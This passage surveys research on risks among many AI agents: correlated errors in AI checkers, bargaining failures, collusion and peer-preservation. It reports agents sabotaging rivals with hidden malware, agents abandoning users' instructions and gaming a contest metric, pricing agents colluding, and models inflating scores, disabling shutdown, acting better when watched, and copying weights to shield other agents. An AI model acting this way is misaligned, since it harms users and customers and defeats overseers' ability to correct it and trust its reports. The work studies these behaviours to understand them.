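In one model, two firms hire one candidate each, in random order. Each firm can rank the candidates using its own recruiter or an algorithm available to both. The algorithm is more accurate than either recruiter, but it gives both firms the same ranking. If both use it, the second firm often gets the candidate the algorithm ranked second, with no independent ranking to correct a mistake.

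The proof starts from an algorithm just accurate enough that, when one firm uses it, the other would do equally well with the algorithm or its own recruiter. A firm that uses a recruiter does better when its rival also uses one, because a recruiter is less accurate than the algorithm and so more likely to leave the best candidate available. Both firms would therefore be better off if both used recruiters than if both used the algorithm. If the algorithm becomes very slightly more accurate, each firm does better by adopting it whatever the other does, but both still end up worse off than if both had used recruiters. This prisoner's dilemma depends on mild assumptions about how rankings go wrong.

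The theorem shows only that some better algorithm has this effect. A perfect algorithm would do no harm, because the firms would hire the two best candidates. The loss may also be modest. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) calculated the largest possible loss in another hiring model and concluded that monoculture did not seem to pose a grave risk to overall welfare there.

Kim and colleagues tested these ideas on real résumés with 20 models. In one simulation, 20 firms each picked a model at random and interviewed the quarter of applicants it ranked highest. About 20% of applicants got no interview anywhere, compared with 0.3% if the firms had chosen applicants at random, though some of those applicants may have suited none of the jobs. In a second simulation, firms competed to fill their posts. Among the firms that used AI, those that all shared one model were the least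 likely to hire the applicants whom people rated highest. Firms that each used a recent model from a different company did best. Those models made more similar errors than randomly selected models did, but their greater accuracy more than made up for this.

### AI systems that check other AI systems

Developers often use one model to grade another's answers or watch its actions. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, studied a simple version of this check, in which two models judge the same claims. It fails when both accept a claim that is false. If the models accept false claims at rates *p*₁ and *p*₂, and their errors have correlation ρ, both accept a false claim with probability

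*p*₁*p*₂ + ρ√(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁)*p*₂(1 − *p*₂)).

If two models each err 10% of the time, both err on the same task 1% of the time if their errors are independent and 3.7% of the time if the correlation between their errors is 0.3. Using a less similar checker that lowered the correlation to 0.2 would reduce the shared error rate to 2.8%. Halving both models' error rates instead, with the correlation still at 0.3, would reduce it to 1.7%.

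Gorbett and colleagues found that accuracy mattered more than low correlation in practice too. They tested 15 openly available models from five families, using simple classifiers to read each model's judgement from its internal activity. In one version of the test, pairing models from different families lowered the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26 but reduced shared acceptance of false claims only from 9.8% to 8.9%. In another version, it did not reduce shared acceptance at all. Using the classifiers instead of the models' direct answers cut the rate from 13.3% to 9.1%, almost entirely because the classifiers were more accurate.

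Similarity can also distort the grades models give each other. In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) had nine models mark other models' answers without access to the correct solutions. Every judge gave higher marks to models whose mistakes resembled its own, even after the researchers controlled for accuracy. For example, a large Qwen model from Alibaba marked 71% of a smaller Qwen model's answers as correct, but only 67% of a more accurate Llama model's answers.

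One way to find errors without knowing the right answers is to ask a model about both a claim and its opposite. A model that accepts both must be wrong about one. After Gorbett and colleagues corrected for the models' tendency to answer yes, this method exposed between 30% and 78% of the shared errors in direct answers, depending on the dataset. In many of the remaining cases, both models accepted the false claim and rejected the true one, which the method can't distinguish from both models being right. Training a checker to be more consistent may therefore make its remaining errors harder to find.

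### Judging sources and sharing evidence

Agents can also make the same mistake because they all trust the same bad source. Anthropic tested whether a single agent could detect such a source. The agent made 10 to 15 decisions, such as which route to take, about a world it couldn't observe directly. Four scripted "scouts" reported overlapping parts of the truth, and one lied at a fixed rate. Nobody warned the agent that a scout might be unreliable, but it could in principle identify the liar by comparing reports. Newer models did better. At higher rates of lying, Mythos 5's accuracy stayed near 85%, while the Sonnet models' accuracy fell to about 62%.

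In the test where four agents held different facts, an agent had to trust a colleague who disagreed with everyone else. Psychologists call this a *hidden profile* task. Over 400 episodes per model, groups did worse than a coin toss on every model except Mythos 5, so the facts they all knew misled most of them. Human groups have the same weakness. Members don't mention what only they know, or they drop it once the others seem to agree.

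Making agents more suspicious in general might help them catch a liar, but it could also lead them to dismiss the one colleague who has the decisive fact. Mythos 5 did well on both tests, which suggests that models can get better at distinguishing the two situations. The hidden-profile result is weaker evidence of a general trend because one model was far ahead of the rest, and something particular to its training could explain the gap.

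### Whether better models fail more alike

Kim and colleagues found that more accurate models made more similar errors, even when they came from different companies. Goel and colleagues found the same among 130 models. They compared models of similar accuracy from different developers, using the measure

(observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement),

where the expected agreement is that of two independent models with the same accuracy. Without this correction, two good models would look alike simply because both are usually right. Similarity rose with accuracy on both of the tests they used.

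Question difficulty probably explains little of the trend. If better models made similar errors because they failed only on the hardest questions, which all models tend to get wrong, similarity should rise sharply with difficulty, but Goel and colleagues found only a slight increase. More capable models may also choose the same wrong options because those options are nearly right. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that their measure can't distinguish these near misses from worse mistakes.

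Both studies used multiple-choice questions and models from early 2025 or before, and later evidence is mixed. In *Same Text, Different Numbers* (2026), replacing an OpenAI model and a Google model with newer ones raised the correlation between their scores for a set of texts only from 0.91 to 0.92. *Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026) found that, against the trend, the two best models, Claude and Gemini, had almost unrelated error patterns across 62 questions (a correlation of 0.12), while the weaker models' patterns had an average correlation of 0.90.

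For copies of one model, it also matters how much of the error is random. *The Hot Mess of AI* (2026) divides error into bias, which is the same on every run, and variance, which changes between runs. Averaging the outputs of many copies can remove the variance but not the bias. As models became more capable, the share of error due to variance tended to fall on easy tasks and rise on hard ones, so copies of a better model might share less of their error on hard tasks.

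Better models may make fewer shared errors even if their errors become more alike. Suppose two models' error rates fall from 20% to 5% while the correlation between their errors doubles from 0.3 to 0.6. By the formula for shared false claims, the rate at which both are wrong falls from 8.8% to 3.1%. But the second model now shares 62% of the first model's errors instead of 44%, so it catches a smaller proportion of them when used as a checker. These illustrative numbers show how a population could become more reliable overall while its internal checks become less useful. People might also check less as failures become rarer, which would leave more of the remaining errors unnoticed.

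The studies of similarity mostly measured answers to fixed questions, so the idea that capable agents will increasingly take the same harmful actions is still conjecture. The effect of speed is also largely conjecture. The flooded job queue shows that agents can overload a system by sending requests many times a second, but Anthropic didn't compare older and newer models in that experiment. Faster agents would leave people less time to step in, though the agents might also notice sooner that a tactic had stopped working.

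## Conflict between agents with incompatible goals

The agents that flooded the job queue obstructed one another without any reason to do harm. When agents have goals that can't all succeed, each may gain by obstructing the others on purpose, and greater skill doesn't remove that incentive. But both sides lose something by fighting, so two skilled bargainers should usually be able to find a deal that leaves both better off than fighting would.

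*Rationalist Explanations for War* (Fearon, 1995) identifies three reasons why rational leaders might fail to agree on a deal that would spare both sides the costs of war. One side may have private information and a reason to lie about it, the two sides may be unable to commit to keeping the deal, or the thing in dispute may be indivisible. None of these requires bad reasoning, so they could also apply to very capable AI agents.

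### Why a good deal can fail

In Fearon's basic example, two sides must divide $100. They can agree on a split, or each can pay $20 to fight for the whole sum with a 50% chance of winning. Fighting is worth $30 to each side, so both do better with any split from $31/$69 to $69/$31. In general, if side A beats side B with probability *p* and their costs of fighting are *c*<sub>A</sub> and *c*<sub>B</sub> (as fractions of the prize), both prefer any deal that gives A a share between *p* − *c*<sub>A</sub> and *p* + *c*<sub>B</sub>. The width of this range equals the total cost of fighting, so lower costs leave less room for a deal.

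Private information can keep the sides from settling within this range. Suppose A's cost is still $20, but B's cost is either $10 or $40 and only B knows which. Fighting is worth $40 to B if its cost is low and $10 if its cost is high. A thinks there is a 60% chance that B's cost is high. A makes one offer, and B accepts if the offer is worth at least as much as fighting.

| A offers B | B's cost is high (60%) | B's cost is low (40%) | A's average |
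|---|---|---|---|
| $40 | B accepts, A keeps $60 | B accepts, A keeps $60 | $60 |
| $10 | B accepts, A keeps $90 | B fights, A expects $30 | $66 |

A does better on average by offering $10, even though this brings a 40% chance of a fight. If they fight, A can expect $30 and B $40, so both would have done better with a split of $55 for A and $45 for B. B can tell A that its cost is low, but A can't tell whether this is true, because B would gain $30 from a successful bluff if its cost were high. A therefore makes the same offer whatever B says. To be believed, B has to do something that a weaker side wouldn't risk, such as mobilising an army, and that can itself start the war.

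Greater capability could make conflict more or less likely. Agents that were better at estimating how much each would lose by fighting would fight less, and with full information A and B wouldn't fight at all. But agents might also get better at hiding what they know, and some facts lose their value once revealed. Before the war of 1904, Russian leaders were almost certain that they could beat Japan, while the Japanese chief of staff put the odds at fifty-fifty if Japan attacked at once. If Japan had explained its plan to the Russians, the plan would have been less likely to work. Similarly, if an AI agent pointed out a flaw in a rival's system to prove that it could break in, the rival could fix the flaw.

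Deals can also fail when both sides know everything. If whoever attacks first in the earlier $100 dispute wins 80% of the time, and fighting costs each side $20, a surprise attack is worth $60 to either side. No split can give both sides $60, so at least one always has a reason to break the peace, even though both would prefer peace to a fight in which they attack at the same time. Fearon doubts that this advantage alone has caused many wars, but it narrows the range of deals that would hold. Very fast agents might gain more from striking first if an attack could succeed before anyone noticed it.

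A shift in power has a similar effect. Suppose $100 is at stake in each of two rounds, and whoever wins a fight in the first round gets the money from both. B would win a fight now with 80% probability, but A is getting stronger, and by the second round B would win with only 10%. After the cost of fighting, attacking now is worth $140 to B. If B waits, A can take the whole $100 in the second round, because a fight would then cost B more than it could expect to win. B can therefore get at most $100 from peace, so it attacks. Both would be better off if A gave up the first $100 and promised B $50 of the second, but A would have no reason to keep that promise. *War as a Commitment Problem* (Powell, 2006) argues that large, rapid shifts in power explain several kinds of war in this way. AI could produce such shifts if one party's agents improved much faster than another's.

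Fearon finds indivisible prizes the least convincing of the three explanations, because the sides can usually take turns, draw lots or compensate the loser. A coin toss for an indivisible $100 prize is worth $50 to each side, more than the $30 each expects from fighting. But whoever loses the toss gets nothing and could still expect $30 from fighting. Powell treats indivisibility as another commitment problem, because both sides prefer a deal to fighting, but nothing makes the loser keep it.

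### The turf war experiment

Anthropic tested what its own models do when several instances have conflicting instructions, after seeing similar behaviour in real use. Each run placed three instances of the same model on separate virtual computers. All three had to rewrite the same Python backend (the part of an application that runs on a server) on a fourth computer, but each was told to use a different language, such as Rust, Go or TypeScript. None knew at first that the others existed. Anthropic did 120 runs per model, each lasting up to four hours.

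Every model tested quickly assumed that the other agents were obstructing it on purpose. Although nobody had told them to attack anyone, the agents protected their own work and sabotaged the others' with increasingly aggressive malware, sometimes while hiding what they were doing. One agent running on Mythos Preview considered locking out its rivals. It called this "very aggressive, potentially harmful to real colleagues", but weighed that harm against the risk of a fight that might never end.

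The runs had four kinds of outcome. In some, one agent won by force, usually by removing the others' access. In others, all but one agent gave up, an outcome labeled passivity. Some ended in a truce, which required every agent to agree, and the rest never settled. With Mythos 5, about 118 of 120 runs (98%) ended in a truce. Most runs with Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 ended by force or never settled. Most runs with Opus 4.8 and the Mythos models settled within two hours.

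In many of the successful runs, an agent realised that the others had conflicting instructions and weren't simply hostile. The agents then left written apologies, removed their malicious code and asked a human to step in. In Fearon's terms, this was an easy dispute to settle, since no agent had much to lose by revealing its instructions. The older models rarely did this. According to Anthropic, they escalated partly because they didn't consider what the other agents were trying to do.

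In some runs with Mythos Preview and Mythos 5, one agent locked the others out before the agents undid this and made peace, so a run that ended in a truce wasn't necessarily peaceful throughout. Force was reversible in this experiment, but a later apology would have helped much less if the first attack had destroyed data or shut down a hospital's records. Anthropic concludes that models that are better at carrying out tasks aren't necessarily better at coordinating, and can use force sooner.

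Differences in training may explain the truces, but the results show that a model can be much more capable than Opus 4.6 and also much more likely to end a dispute by agreement.

### When agents settle at their users' expense

A backend is hard to divide among agents that each want it in a different language. In several episodes, the Mythos 5 agents settled this conflict by a method similar to drawing lots. They agreed to compare the application's performance in each language and let the winner keep the codebase. When Rust won, the Go and TypeScript agents accepted the result and abandoned their users' instructions.

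The losing agents kept the deal after they lost, which Fearon's bargainers have trouble doing. It is harder to judge whether the result was good for their users. A fair contest gives each user a one-in-three chance of getting what they asked for, and that may be better than hours of sabotage that leave nobody with a working program. But the users chose neither the contest nor the measure of success, and a user might have wanted Go because the rest of the company used it, regardless of its speed.

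The contest also wasn't entirely fair, because the Rust agent looked for measures that would seem neutral to the others but favour Rust. Its private reasoning included a warning not to "be seen as metric shopping". So an agent can negotiate skilfully for its own user while the other users lose something they never agreed to risk.

A human lawyer may negotiate freely but usually needs the client's approval to settle. A similar rule for agents would have stopped the Go and TypeScript agents from conceding without approval, but it would have left the dispute open until someone answered. Agents that can make and keep private bargains could also use that ability to cooperate against third parties.

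### Promises that other agents can check

People find it hard to bind themselves because they can always change their minds. An AI system might be able to bind itself by handing a decision to a program that it can't later alter and letting the other side read the program. This could solve the one-round prisoner's dilemma from the database example, which skill alone could not solve.

Suppose each company submits a program to act for it, and each program can read the other before it chooses. One such program restrains its requests if the other program is identical to itself, and rushes otherwise. If both companies submit this program, each gets 3. If A's company submits anything else, B's program rushes and A's company gets at most 1. The same holds for B's company, so neither gains by switching. In 2004 Moshe Tennenholtz named this kind of stable outcome a *program equilibrium*.

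The simple version fails if two companies write the same idea in slightly different code, because both would then rush. It also helps less when the sides disagree about which outcome is fair. *Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements* (Sauerberg and Oesterheld, 2026) describes a general result called a folk theorem. With suitable commitments, any achievable outcome can be an equilibrium if it gives each player at least what that player could guarantee alone. In the database game, each company can guarantee itself 1, so an equal split of 3 and 3 qualifies. A deal in which A rushes half the time while B always restrains also qualifies, giving A an average of 4 and B an average of 1.5. Programs can enforce either deal, but the companies still have to choose one.

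An AI agent is also much harder to read than a ten-line program, because nobody can reliably work out from a neural network's vast number of weights what the agent would do in every situation. Agents would more plausibly bind themselves through small programs or subagents whose instructions others could audit. A company would then have to show its rival the instructions that govern its bargaining and make sure its main agent couldn't get around them.

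### The race to commit first

Credible commitments can also make conflict worse. In the game of Chicken, two drivers head towards each other and each can swerve or keep going. Sauerberg and Oesterheld use a version with these payoffs, A's first:

| | B swerves | B keeps going |
|---|---|---|
| A swerves | 3, 3 | 1, 5 |
| A keeps going | 5, 1 | −9, −9 |

If A throws its steering wheel out of the window and B sees this, B's best choice is to swerve, so A gets 5. B would like to do the same to A. *The Commitment Races problem* (Kokotajlo, 2019) argues that agents that care only about the consequences of their actions could therefore race to bind themselves before they have thought carefully. An agent loses the race if it learns of the other's commitment before making its own, so the winner needn't be the agent that commits earlier in time.

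The danger is that both commit before either learns what the other has done. Let *r* be the chance that B has already committed. If A commits without checking, its expected payoff is 5(1 − *r*) − 9*r*. If A waits, it can swerve if B has committed. Suppose that both swerve otherwise. A's expected payoff from waiting is then 3(1 − *r*) + *r*, so committing is better whenever *r* is below 1/6. If both sides commit with probability 1/6, they crash in one case out of 36. If each wrongly believes that the other will wait, both commit and they crash every time.

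Commitments to fairness can also lead to conflict. In Kokotajlo's example, two very advanced AI systems each decide to punish anyone who demands more than a fair share. They use different standard formulas for fairness, and when they meet years later, each regards the other's demand as bullying. Their rules lock them into a war, although each system adopted its rule to discourage aggression.

One objection is that systems this capable would see the disaster coming. Kokotajlo replies that the pressure to commit early works against the thinking that would reveal the danger, though he isn't certain that commitment races will be a big problem. The same disagreement came up over *CLR's Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda* (2026), published by the Center on Long-Term Risk, which researches conflict between AI systems. One reader suggested that smart agents could adopt a policy that makes threats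 against them unprofitable. The reply was that another agent might already have committed to a threat while expecting a different policy. This reply seems right on this point, because a policy can only deter an agent that learns about it, or correctly predicts it, before making a commitment.

Fast agents would also leave people less time to intervene. In July 1914 the British foreign secretary may not have realised until the 29th that Germany needed a stronger warning, and by then military and diplomatic moves had made it harder for Austria and Germany to back down. Agents could exchange threats and countermeasures within minutes. In the turf war experiment, many agents asked for a human, but such requests are of little use if the decisive move comes before anyone reads them.

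### Making a clash less costly

A *safe Pareto improvement* is a change to how parties bargain that leaves every party at least as well off, however they would otherwise have bargained. *Safe Pareto Improvements for Delegated Game Playing* (Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2021) illustrates the idea with two countries that both want a desert containing oil. Each country appoints a representative to decide whether to demand the desert. If only one country demands it, that country gets a payoff of 2 and the other gets 0. If neither does, each gets 1. If both do, they fight a war and each gets −3.

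The countries could instead tell their representatives to send unarmed leaders, but to choose as though clashing demands would still give each country −3. The representatives then base their decisions on the same numbers as before, so they should make the same choices. If both make demands, neither has an army, so each country gets 1 instead of −3. Every other outcome stays the same. The countries don't have to predict how often demands will clash or agree on who deserves the oil.

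The argument assumes that the representatives never choose an option when another is better whatever the other side does, and that they play games with the same structure in the same way. Each country's instruction must also depend on the other giving a matching one. Otherwise a country could send its army against an unarmed neighbour.

Two AI systems could bargain as usual and, if that failed, accept the result of a simulated war in place of a real one. An AI system could also build a successor with a *surrogate goal*, a harmless extra aim that it cares about slightly more than its original goal. An opponent would then gain more by threatening the surrogate goal, and carrying out that threat would do less real damage.

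Sauerberg and Oesterheld extend the idea with money. In Chicken, two sides could agree never to crash, write "keep going" or "swerve" on slips of paper, and then use payments to give each side the result it would have got by playing what it wrote. If both wrote "keep going", they would have to pay out 24 between them to bring each side down to the −9 it would have got from crashing. Before they play, they sell an outsider the right to this payment. If each side writes "keep going" one time in six, the right is worth 24/36, or about 0.67, and the two sides share the price. Their expected total rises from 5.33 to 6, the most they could get without the outsider. The sale must not affect how they play, and the outsider must have no way to influence them.

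Sauerberg and Oesterheld generated 50,000 random two-player games at each of seven sizes to see how often safe improvements exist. Letting players pay each other made such improvements possible in many more games and increased the gains. Payments also tended to make it harder for players to agree on an improvement, since they can shift the gains from one player to the other. These experiments show what ideal players could achieve but don't test whether AI agents would find or accept the improvements.

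There are several reasons why an agent might refuse. The Center on Long-Term Risk discusses four conditions that could matter:

- Each side needs some assurance that the other won't demand more because a clash has become less costly. Insurance companies face the same problem when customers take less care with insured property.
- An agent may need to check what the other would have done in situations that never arise, which is harder than checking what it did.
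- The sides have to choose the same improvement, and the choice can become a new dispute.
- Neither side can already have made a commitment that rules the improvement out.

*Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé, 2024) addresses some of these problems with programs that renegotiate. Each program first makes its original demand. If the demands are incompatible, both programs propose a better outcome and accept it if their proposals match. Under some conditions, each side prefers to use such a program, and neither ends up worse off than if it had given in completely. The proof assumes that the sides commit independently, that they can verify how each program would have responded to other programs, and that neither expects the other to punish it for taking part.

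The Center on Long-Term Risk thinks that advanced AI systems will probably use safe Pareto improvements without special encouragement, but it worries that people or earlier systems could rule them out by accident. For example, a developer might forbid an AI system from changing its goals without human approval. This rule is sensible for most purposes, but it would prevent the system from adopting a surrogate goal if nobody were available to approve it. The organisation has found current models mostly poor at reasoning about these ideas, although it describes this evidence as anecdotal.

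### Rival developers and higher stakes

The readiness to attack seen in the turf war probably extends beyond Anthropic's models. The three agents were copies of one model, with ordinary programming tasks and no instruction to compete, yet they assumed the others were hostile and escalated. Agents from different developers would have less in common and less reason to expect goodwill, though developers could train them to check for conflicting instructions before acting.

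There is much less reason to expect the 98% truce rate to carry over to groups that include another developer's agents. A single agent can prevent a truce by refusing it. When Mythos 5 met copies of itself, all three were likely to respond similarly to an apology or a proposed contest. An agent from another developer might treat the apology as a trick, or use the pause to lock the others out.

Higher stakes would also change the incentives. A company fighting for a large contract has a reason to hide its lowest acceptable price, whereas the turf war agents had little to lose by revealing their instructions. If the stakes rise and the cost of fighting doesn't, the range of deals both sides would accept also shrinks as a share of the prize. With costs of $20 each and an even chance of winning, that range covers 40% of a $100 prize but only 4% of a $1,000 prize. Better reasoning should therefore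 prevent many conflicts caused by misunderstanding, but it can't be relied on to prevent those in which one side gains by bluffing or striking first.

Principals might also train away the behaviour that made some of the truces possible. A company whose agent gave up a valuable contract after losing an improvised contest would probably want a more stubborn agent next time. If every company trained its agents this way, each agent would be more loyal to its own principal, but the agents would find it harder to make peace. An arbitrator that all the principals had accepted in advance could help, because an agent could then concede without disobeying its principal.

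Program equilibrium and safe Pareto improvements can work between agents from different developers, but only if each side can verify the other's commitments. Copies of one model may be able to predict each other fairly well without inspection. Rival developers keep their models' weights secret, so they would have to either reveal something about how their agents bargain or trust a neutral party to run the programs for both.

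## Collusion between agents

An agent that can predict its rivals and keep a bargain with them has less need to fight them, but it can use the same skills to cooperate with them in ways that harm others. For example, when two sellers' agents stop undercutting each other, their conflict ends but their customers pay higher prices.

Collusion is *explicit* when agents agree on what to do, for example by exchanging messages about a minimum price. It is *tacit* when they reach the same result without an agreement, by watching and responding to one another. For example, when one petrol station raises its price and the station across the road follows, drivers can pay as much as if the owners had agreed on the price. Competition law mostly targets agreements, so tacit collusion is much harder to prosecute.

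A company's incentive to stop collusion by its agents depends on who the collusion harms. Sellers whose agents collude against customers make more money, so they have little reason to look for the cause. But if a company uses one agent to check another and the checker hides the other's failures, the company is harmed and would want to stop it, though it may never find out.

### When high prices can last

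Suppose *n* sellers offer the same product and have the same cost per unit, and customers buy from whoever is cheapest. Sellers that tie for the lowest price split the sales equally. Economists call this a Bertrand market. If the sellers meet only once, each gains by charging a penny less than the others, so the price falls to cost and nobody makes a profit, even with only two sellers.

Repetition changes this, as it did in the database example. Let Π be the total profit per round at the most profitable price, so each of the *n* sellers earns Π/*n*. Each seller values profit in the next round at a fraction δ of the same profit now. They all charge the most profitable price until one undercuts it, and from then on they all charge cost.

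Keeping the price high is worth Π/*n* in every round, or Π/(*n*(1 − δ)) in total. A seller that undercuts by a penny takes almost the whole of Π once and earns nothing afterwards. Keeping the price high is therefore at least as good when Π/(*n*(1 − δ)) ≥ Π, which simplifies to

δ ≥ 1 − 1/*n*.

To sustain collusion, two sellers need a discount factor δ of at least 0.5, three need 0.67 and eight need 0.875. Collusion gets harder with more sellers because each has a smaller share to lose and more rivals to take sales from.

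The condition assumes that everyone notices a price cut by the next round. If the others take *k* rounds to notice, the cheating seller collects Π in each of those rounds, and the condition becomes δ^*k* ≥ 1 − 1/*n*. With a delay of five rounds, three sellers need a δ of 0.92 and eight need 0.97.

Software can watch and change prices constantly, so a round can be very short. If a seller values profit a year from now at 90% of profit today and sets prices once a year, δ is 0.9 and at most ten such sellers can collude. If it sets prices daily and its rivals respond the next day, δ is about 0.9997 and more than 3,000 sellers can collude. Impatience is therefore unlikely to stop fast pricing agents from colluding.

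A short horizon might prevent collusion. If a seller's discount factor δ would otherwise be 0.95 but there is a 10% chance each round that the market closes, its effective δ is 0.855, which is enough to sustain collusion among six sellers but not seven. If everyone knows which round is the last, no one can be punished later for undercutting in that round, so everyone undercuts. Because they will undercut in the last round anyway, the threat of punishment no longer deters undercutting in the round before, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round.

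High prices aren't guaranteed even when the condition holds. Charging cost in every round is also stable, because no seller can gain by raising its price alone. To keep prices high, the sellers have to settle on a price and interpret each other's moves in the same way, which is easier if they use similar strategies. Copies of one model with the same data can probably coordinate more easily.

### Pricing experiments

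Anthropic put between three and eight agents in a Bertrand game, gave them identical wholesale prices, and told them to maximise their own profits. When the agents had a private channel, they began colluding almost immediately. One agent warned in the first round that a price war "just burns everyone's margin", and by the third round the agents had explicitly agreed on minimum prices. When they had no way to send messages, they matched each other's prices to the penny through a public listings board.

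Anthropic describes both results as collusion, but the evidence is much stronger for the agents with a private channel. Sellers with identical costs would also charge identical prices under perfect competition, so matching prices indicate collusion only if they are well above cost, and Anthropic didn't report price levels.

*Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer, 2024) measured how far prices rise when agents can't talk to each other. Two agents running on GPT-4 set prices for 300 rounds. Each saw both sellers' past prices and its own sales and profits, and could leave notes for itself. Their instructions were to seek long-run profit, and didn't mention cooperation or that the rival was a computer. The two products differed slightly, so a seller that charged more than its rival still kept some customers. Each unit cost 1 to make, the competitive price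 was 1.47, and a monopolist selling both products would have charged 1.92.

The wording of the instructions made a large difference, though neither version would look suspicious to a regulator. Some agents read a reminder that pricing below a competitor usually sells more. Over 21 runs, they charged an average of 1.69 in the last 50 rounds, about halfway between the competitive and monopoly prices. Agents that instead read a warning not to undermine profitability charged more, sometimes above the monopoly price, and earned close to monopoly profits.

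In February 2026 Fish and colleagues repeated the experiment on GPT-5.2 with the profitability warning. The average price was 1.79 (median 1.72), 22% above the competitive level. Profits were about halfway between the competitive and monopoly levels, whereas GPT-4's had been close to the monopoly level. So the problem persisted after two years of progress, but this comparison doesn't show that it grew.

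To test whether agents kept prices up to avoid a price war, Fish and colleagues rewound the runs and replaced an agent's plan with a sentence about avoiding a price war. The agent's next price rose by 0.039 on average. Sentences recommending undercutting lowered it by 0.038. The agents responded only mildly to each other's prices. Even with the profitability warning, they followed a rival's cut of 0.10 with a cut of only about 0.01 in the next round, far short of the permanent price war in the theory. Prices may therefore have stayed high partly because the models tended to avoid cutting them, whether or not a rival would have retaliated.

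This is one reason to be careful with the word "collusion". Fish and colleagues use it for any prices above the competitive level that learning algorithms produce without human design. *How language model agents reshape price competition* (2026) avoids the term because of its legal meaning but reports a similar result in a setting where high prices are harder to sustain. Agents modelled on those of Fish and colleagues kept prices high even when the cheapest seller won every customer. Standard pricing algorithms tend to end up near the competitive price in such markets.

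*On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (Keppo, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested what happens when sellers are less alike. Its agents ran on DeepSeek-R1, an openly available model. "Patient" agents were instructed to maximise long-term profit.

| Sellers | Price above the competitive level |
|---|---|
| Two patient agents | 22% |
| Three patient agents | 36% |
| Four patient agents | 11% |
| Five patient agents | 3% |
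| One patient agent and one short-sighted agent | 10% |
| Two agents with unequal access to past prices | 7% |
| A patient agent and a simpler learning algorithm | 2% to 8% |
| A larger and a smaller model, both patient | 21% |

Three sellers raised prices further above the competitive level than two sellers did, perhaps partly because an extra seller lowers that level. Five sellers never managed to collude. In the simple Bertrand model, five sellers need a discount factor δ of only 0.8 to sustain collusion, so these agents probably failed to coordinate, and were not just impatient. A private channel makes it much easier to agree on a price, which may be why Anthropic's agents needed only three rounds.

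Two short-sighted agents priced at about the competitive level, as the theory predicts. But when Fish and colleagues told GPT-4 agents to prefer earlier profits, the average price only fell from 1.689 to 1.685. Keppo and colleagues gave their agents specific time horizons, which may have been easier to act on than a general preference. They also found that agents running on GPT-5-mini responded to an explicit instruction to avoid collusion, so a seller that wants to compete honestly can include one.

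In other experiments, agents chose how much to produce instead of what to charge. In *Strategic AI in Cournot Markets* (2026), five firms run by GPT-4 kept prices above the competitive level, mainly because the largest firms produced less. The firms also chose the most profitable level of investment 99.8% of the time, so their high prices don't seem to come from a failure to work out what was most profitable. In *Strategic Collusion of LLM Agents* (2024), agents that could sell several products divided the market among themselves without being told to.

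### Copies that expect each other to think alike

In theory, copies could keep prices high without meeting again or threatening to punish anyone, because each copy could use the superrational reasoning from the database example and expect the others to choose as it does. An investigator would then find no messages or retaliation.

The same reasoning could undermine checks on AI systems. Suppose 20 agents each review a plan that would harm their principal, and each has a 90% chance of keeping quiet about it. If they decide independently, all 20 keep quiet only 12% of the time. If they are copies that always decide alike, all 20 keep quiet 90% of the time, and the 19 extra reviewers add nothing. Correlated errors also make extra honest reviewers less useful, but these agents would be keeping quiet on purpose.

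Copies that share a goal don't need this reasoning to collude. When copies set prices for rival sellers, each serves a different principal and has to rely on the others not to undercut it. But if all the copies want the same outcome, such as keeping their developer from changing their shared values, each has a reason to help the others regardless of what they do in return.

There is little evidence that current agents cooperate for these reasons. In Anthropic's repeated prisoner's dilemma, the copies made matching choices, but they all defected. These reasons also don't easily explain the high prices that Fish and colleagues found, because those agents didn't know they were facing a copy. In a better test, agents would play a single round against opponents of varying similarity to them, and would be told how similar each opponent is.

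### Models that protect other models

In *Peer-Preservation in Frontier Models* (Potter and colleagues, 2026), eight models did office tasks in which following the rules would lead to the shutdown of another AI agent. In one task, a model scored 20 of the other agent's answers, knowing that the company would shut that agent down if its average score fell below a threshold. The researchers had chosen answers that deserved to fail. The model could also read a record of how trustworthy the other agent had been in earlier games, but nobody asked it to protect that agent.

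All eight models sometimes protected another agent by inflating scores, disabling shutdown settings, behaving better when they believed people were watching, or copying the other agent's weights to another server. They did this more often for agents that had been cooperative, but they did it even for uncooperative ones. The highest rate for any combination of model and task was 99%, which was not typical.

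Critics had objected that earlier tests, in which models resisted their own shutdown, used prompts that heavily stressed completing a goal. Dawn Song, one of the researchers, told Fortune (2026) that the new prompts didn't mention protecting other models at all. But the prompts told models they couldn't ask for clarification and didn't need permission to complete the task. A model with doubts therefore had few legitimate ways to raise them besides refusing.

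A model might also copy the weights because they look like a valuable file that someone is about to delete by mistake. A follow-up by the same team, *Frontier models resist the shutdown of other models*, controlled for this by replacing the weights with a customer database. It also reproduced the protective behaviour in Gemini CLI and OpenCode, two programs for running coding agents. Outside staged tests, agents took unauthorised actions to help one another in the July 2026 incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face.

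*Peer-Preservation in LLMs* repeated part of the original study on five of the eight models, using only the behaviours for which Potter and colleagues had found statistically significant effects. In most scenarios, models again gave more protection to agents with a better record, but the size of the effect was less consistent. Results for GPT-5.2 and Claude Haiku 4.5 were within 10 percentage points of the original, but some for Gemini 3 Flash differed by more than 20.

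The replication also replaced the other agent with a human employee who would lose their job after a low score. Across four models, protection for humans and for AI agents didn't differ significantly. According to Fortune (2026), Potter and colleagues had suggested that the cause might be a general aversion to harming others or "something resembling AI solidarity". The comparison favours the general aversion, which is somewhat reassuring because it gives less reason to expect AI systems to side with each other against people. However, an evaluator that inflates scores to avoid harming others is still unreliable.

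More capable models weren't clearly more likely to protect other agents. Among five models in Alibaba's Qwen3.5 family, larger models tended to do so less, though the decline was uneven. More time to reason increased protection in Gemini 3 Flash and reduced it in GPT-5.2 and Kimi K2.5. Later training of one small open model, OLMo-3-7B, mostly changed the form of the behaviour. The rate of copying weights fell from 9.1% to 2.8%, while the rate of behaving well only when observed rose from 0.7% to 5.0%. Testing only for copied weights would have greatly overstated how well the training worked.

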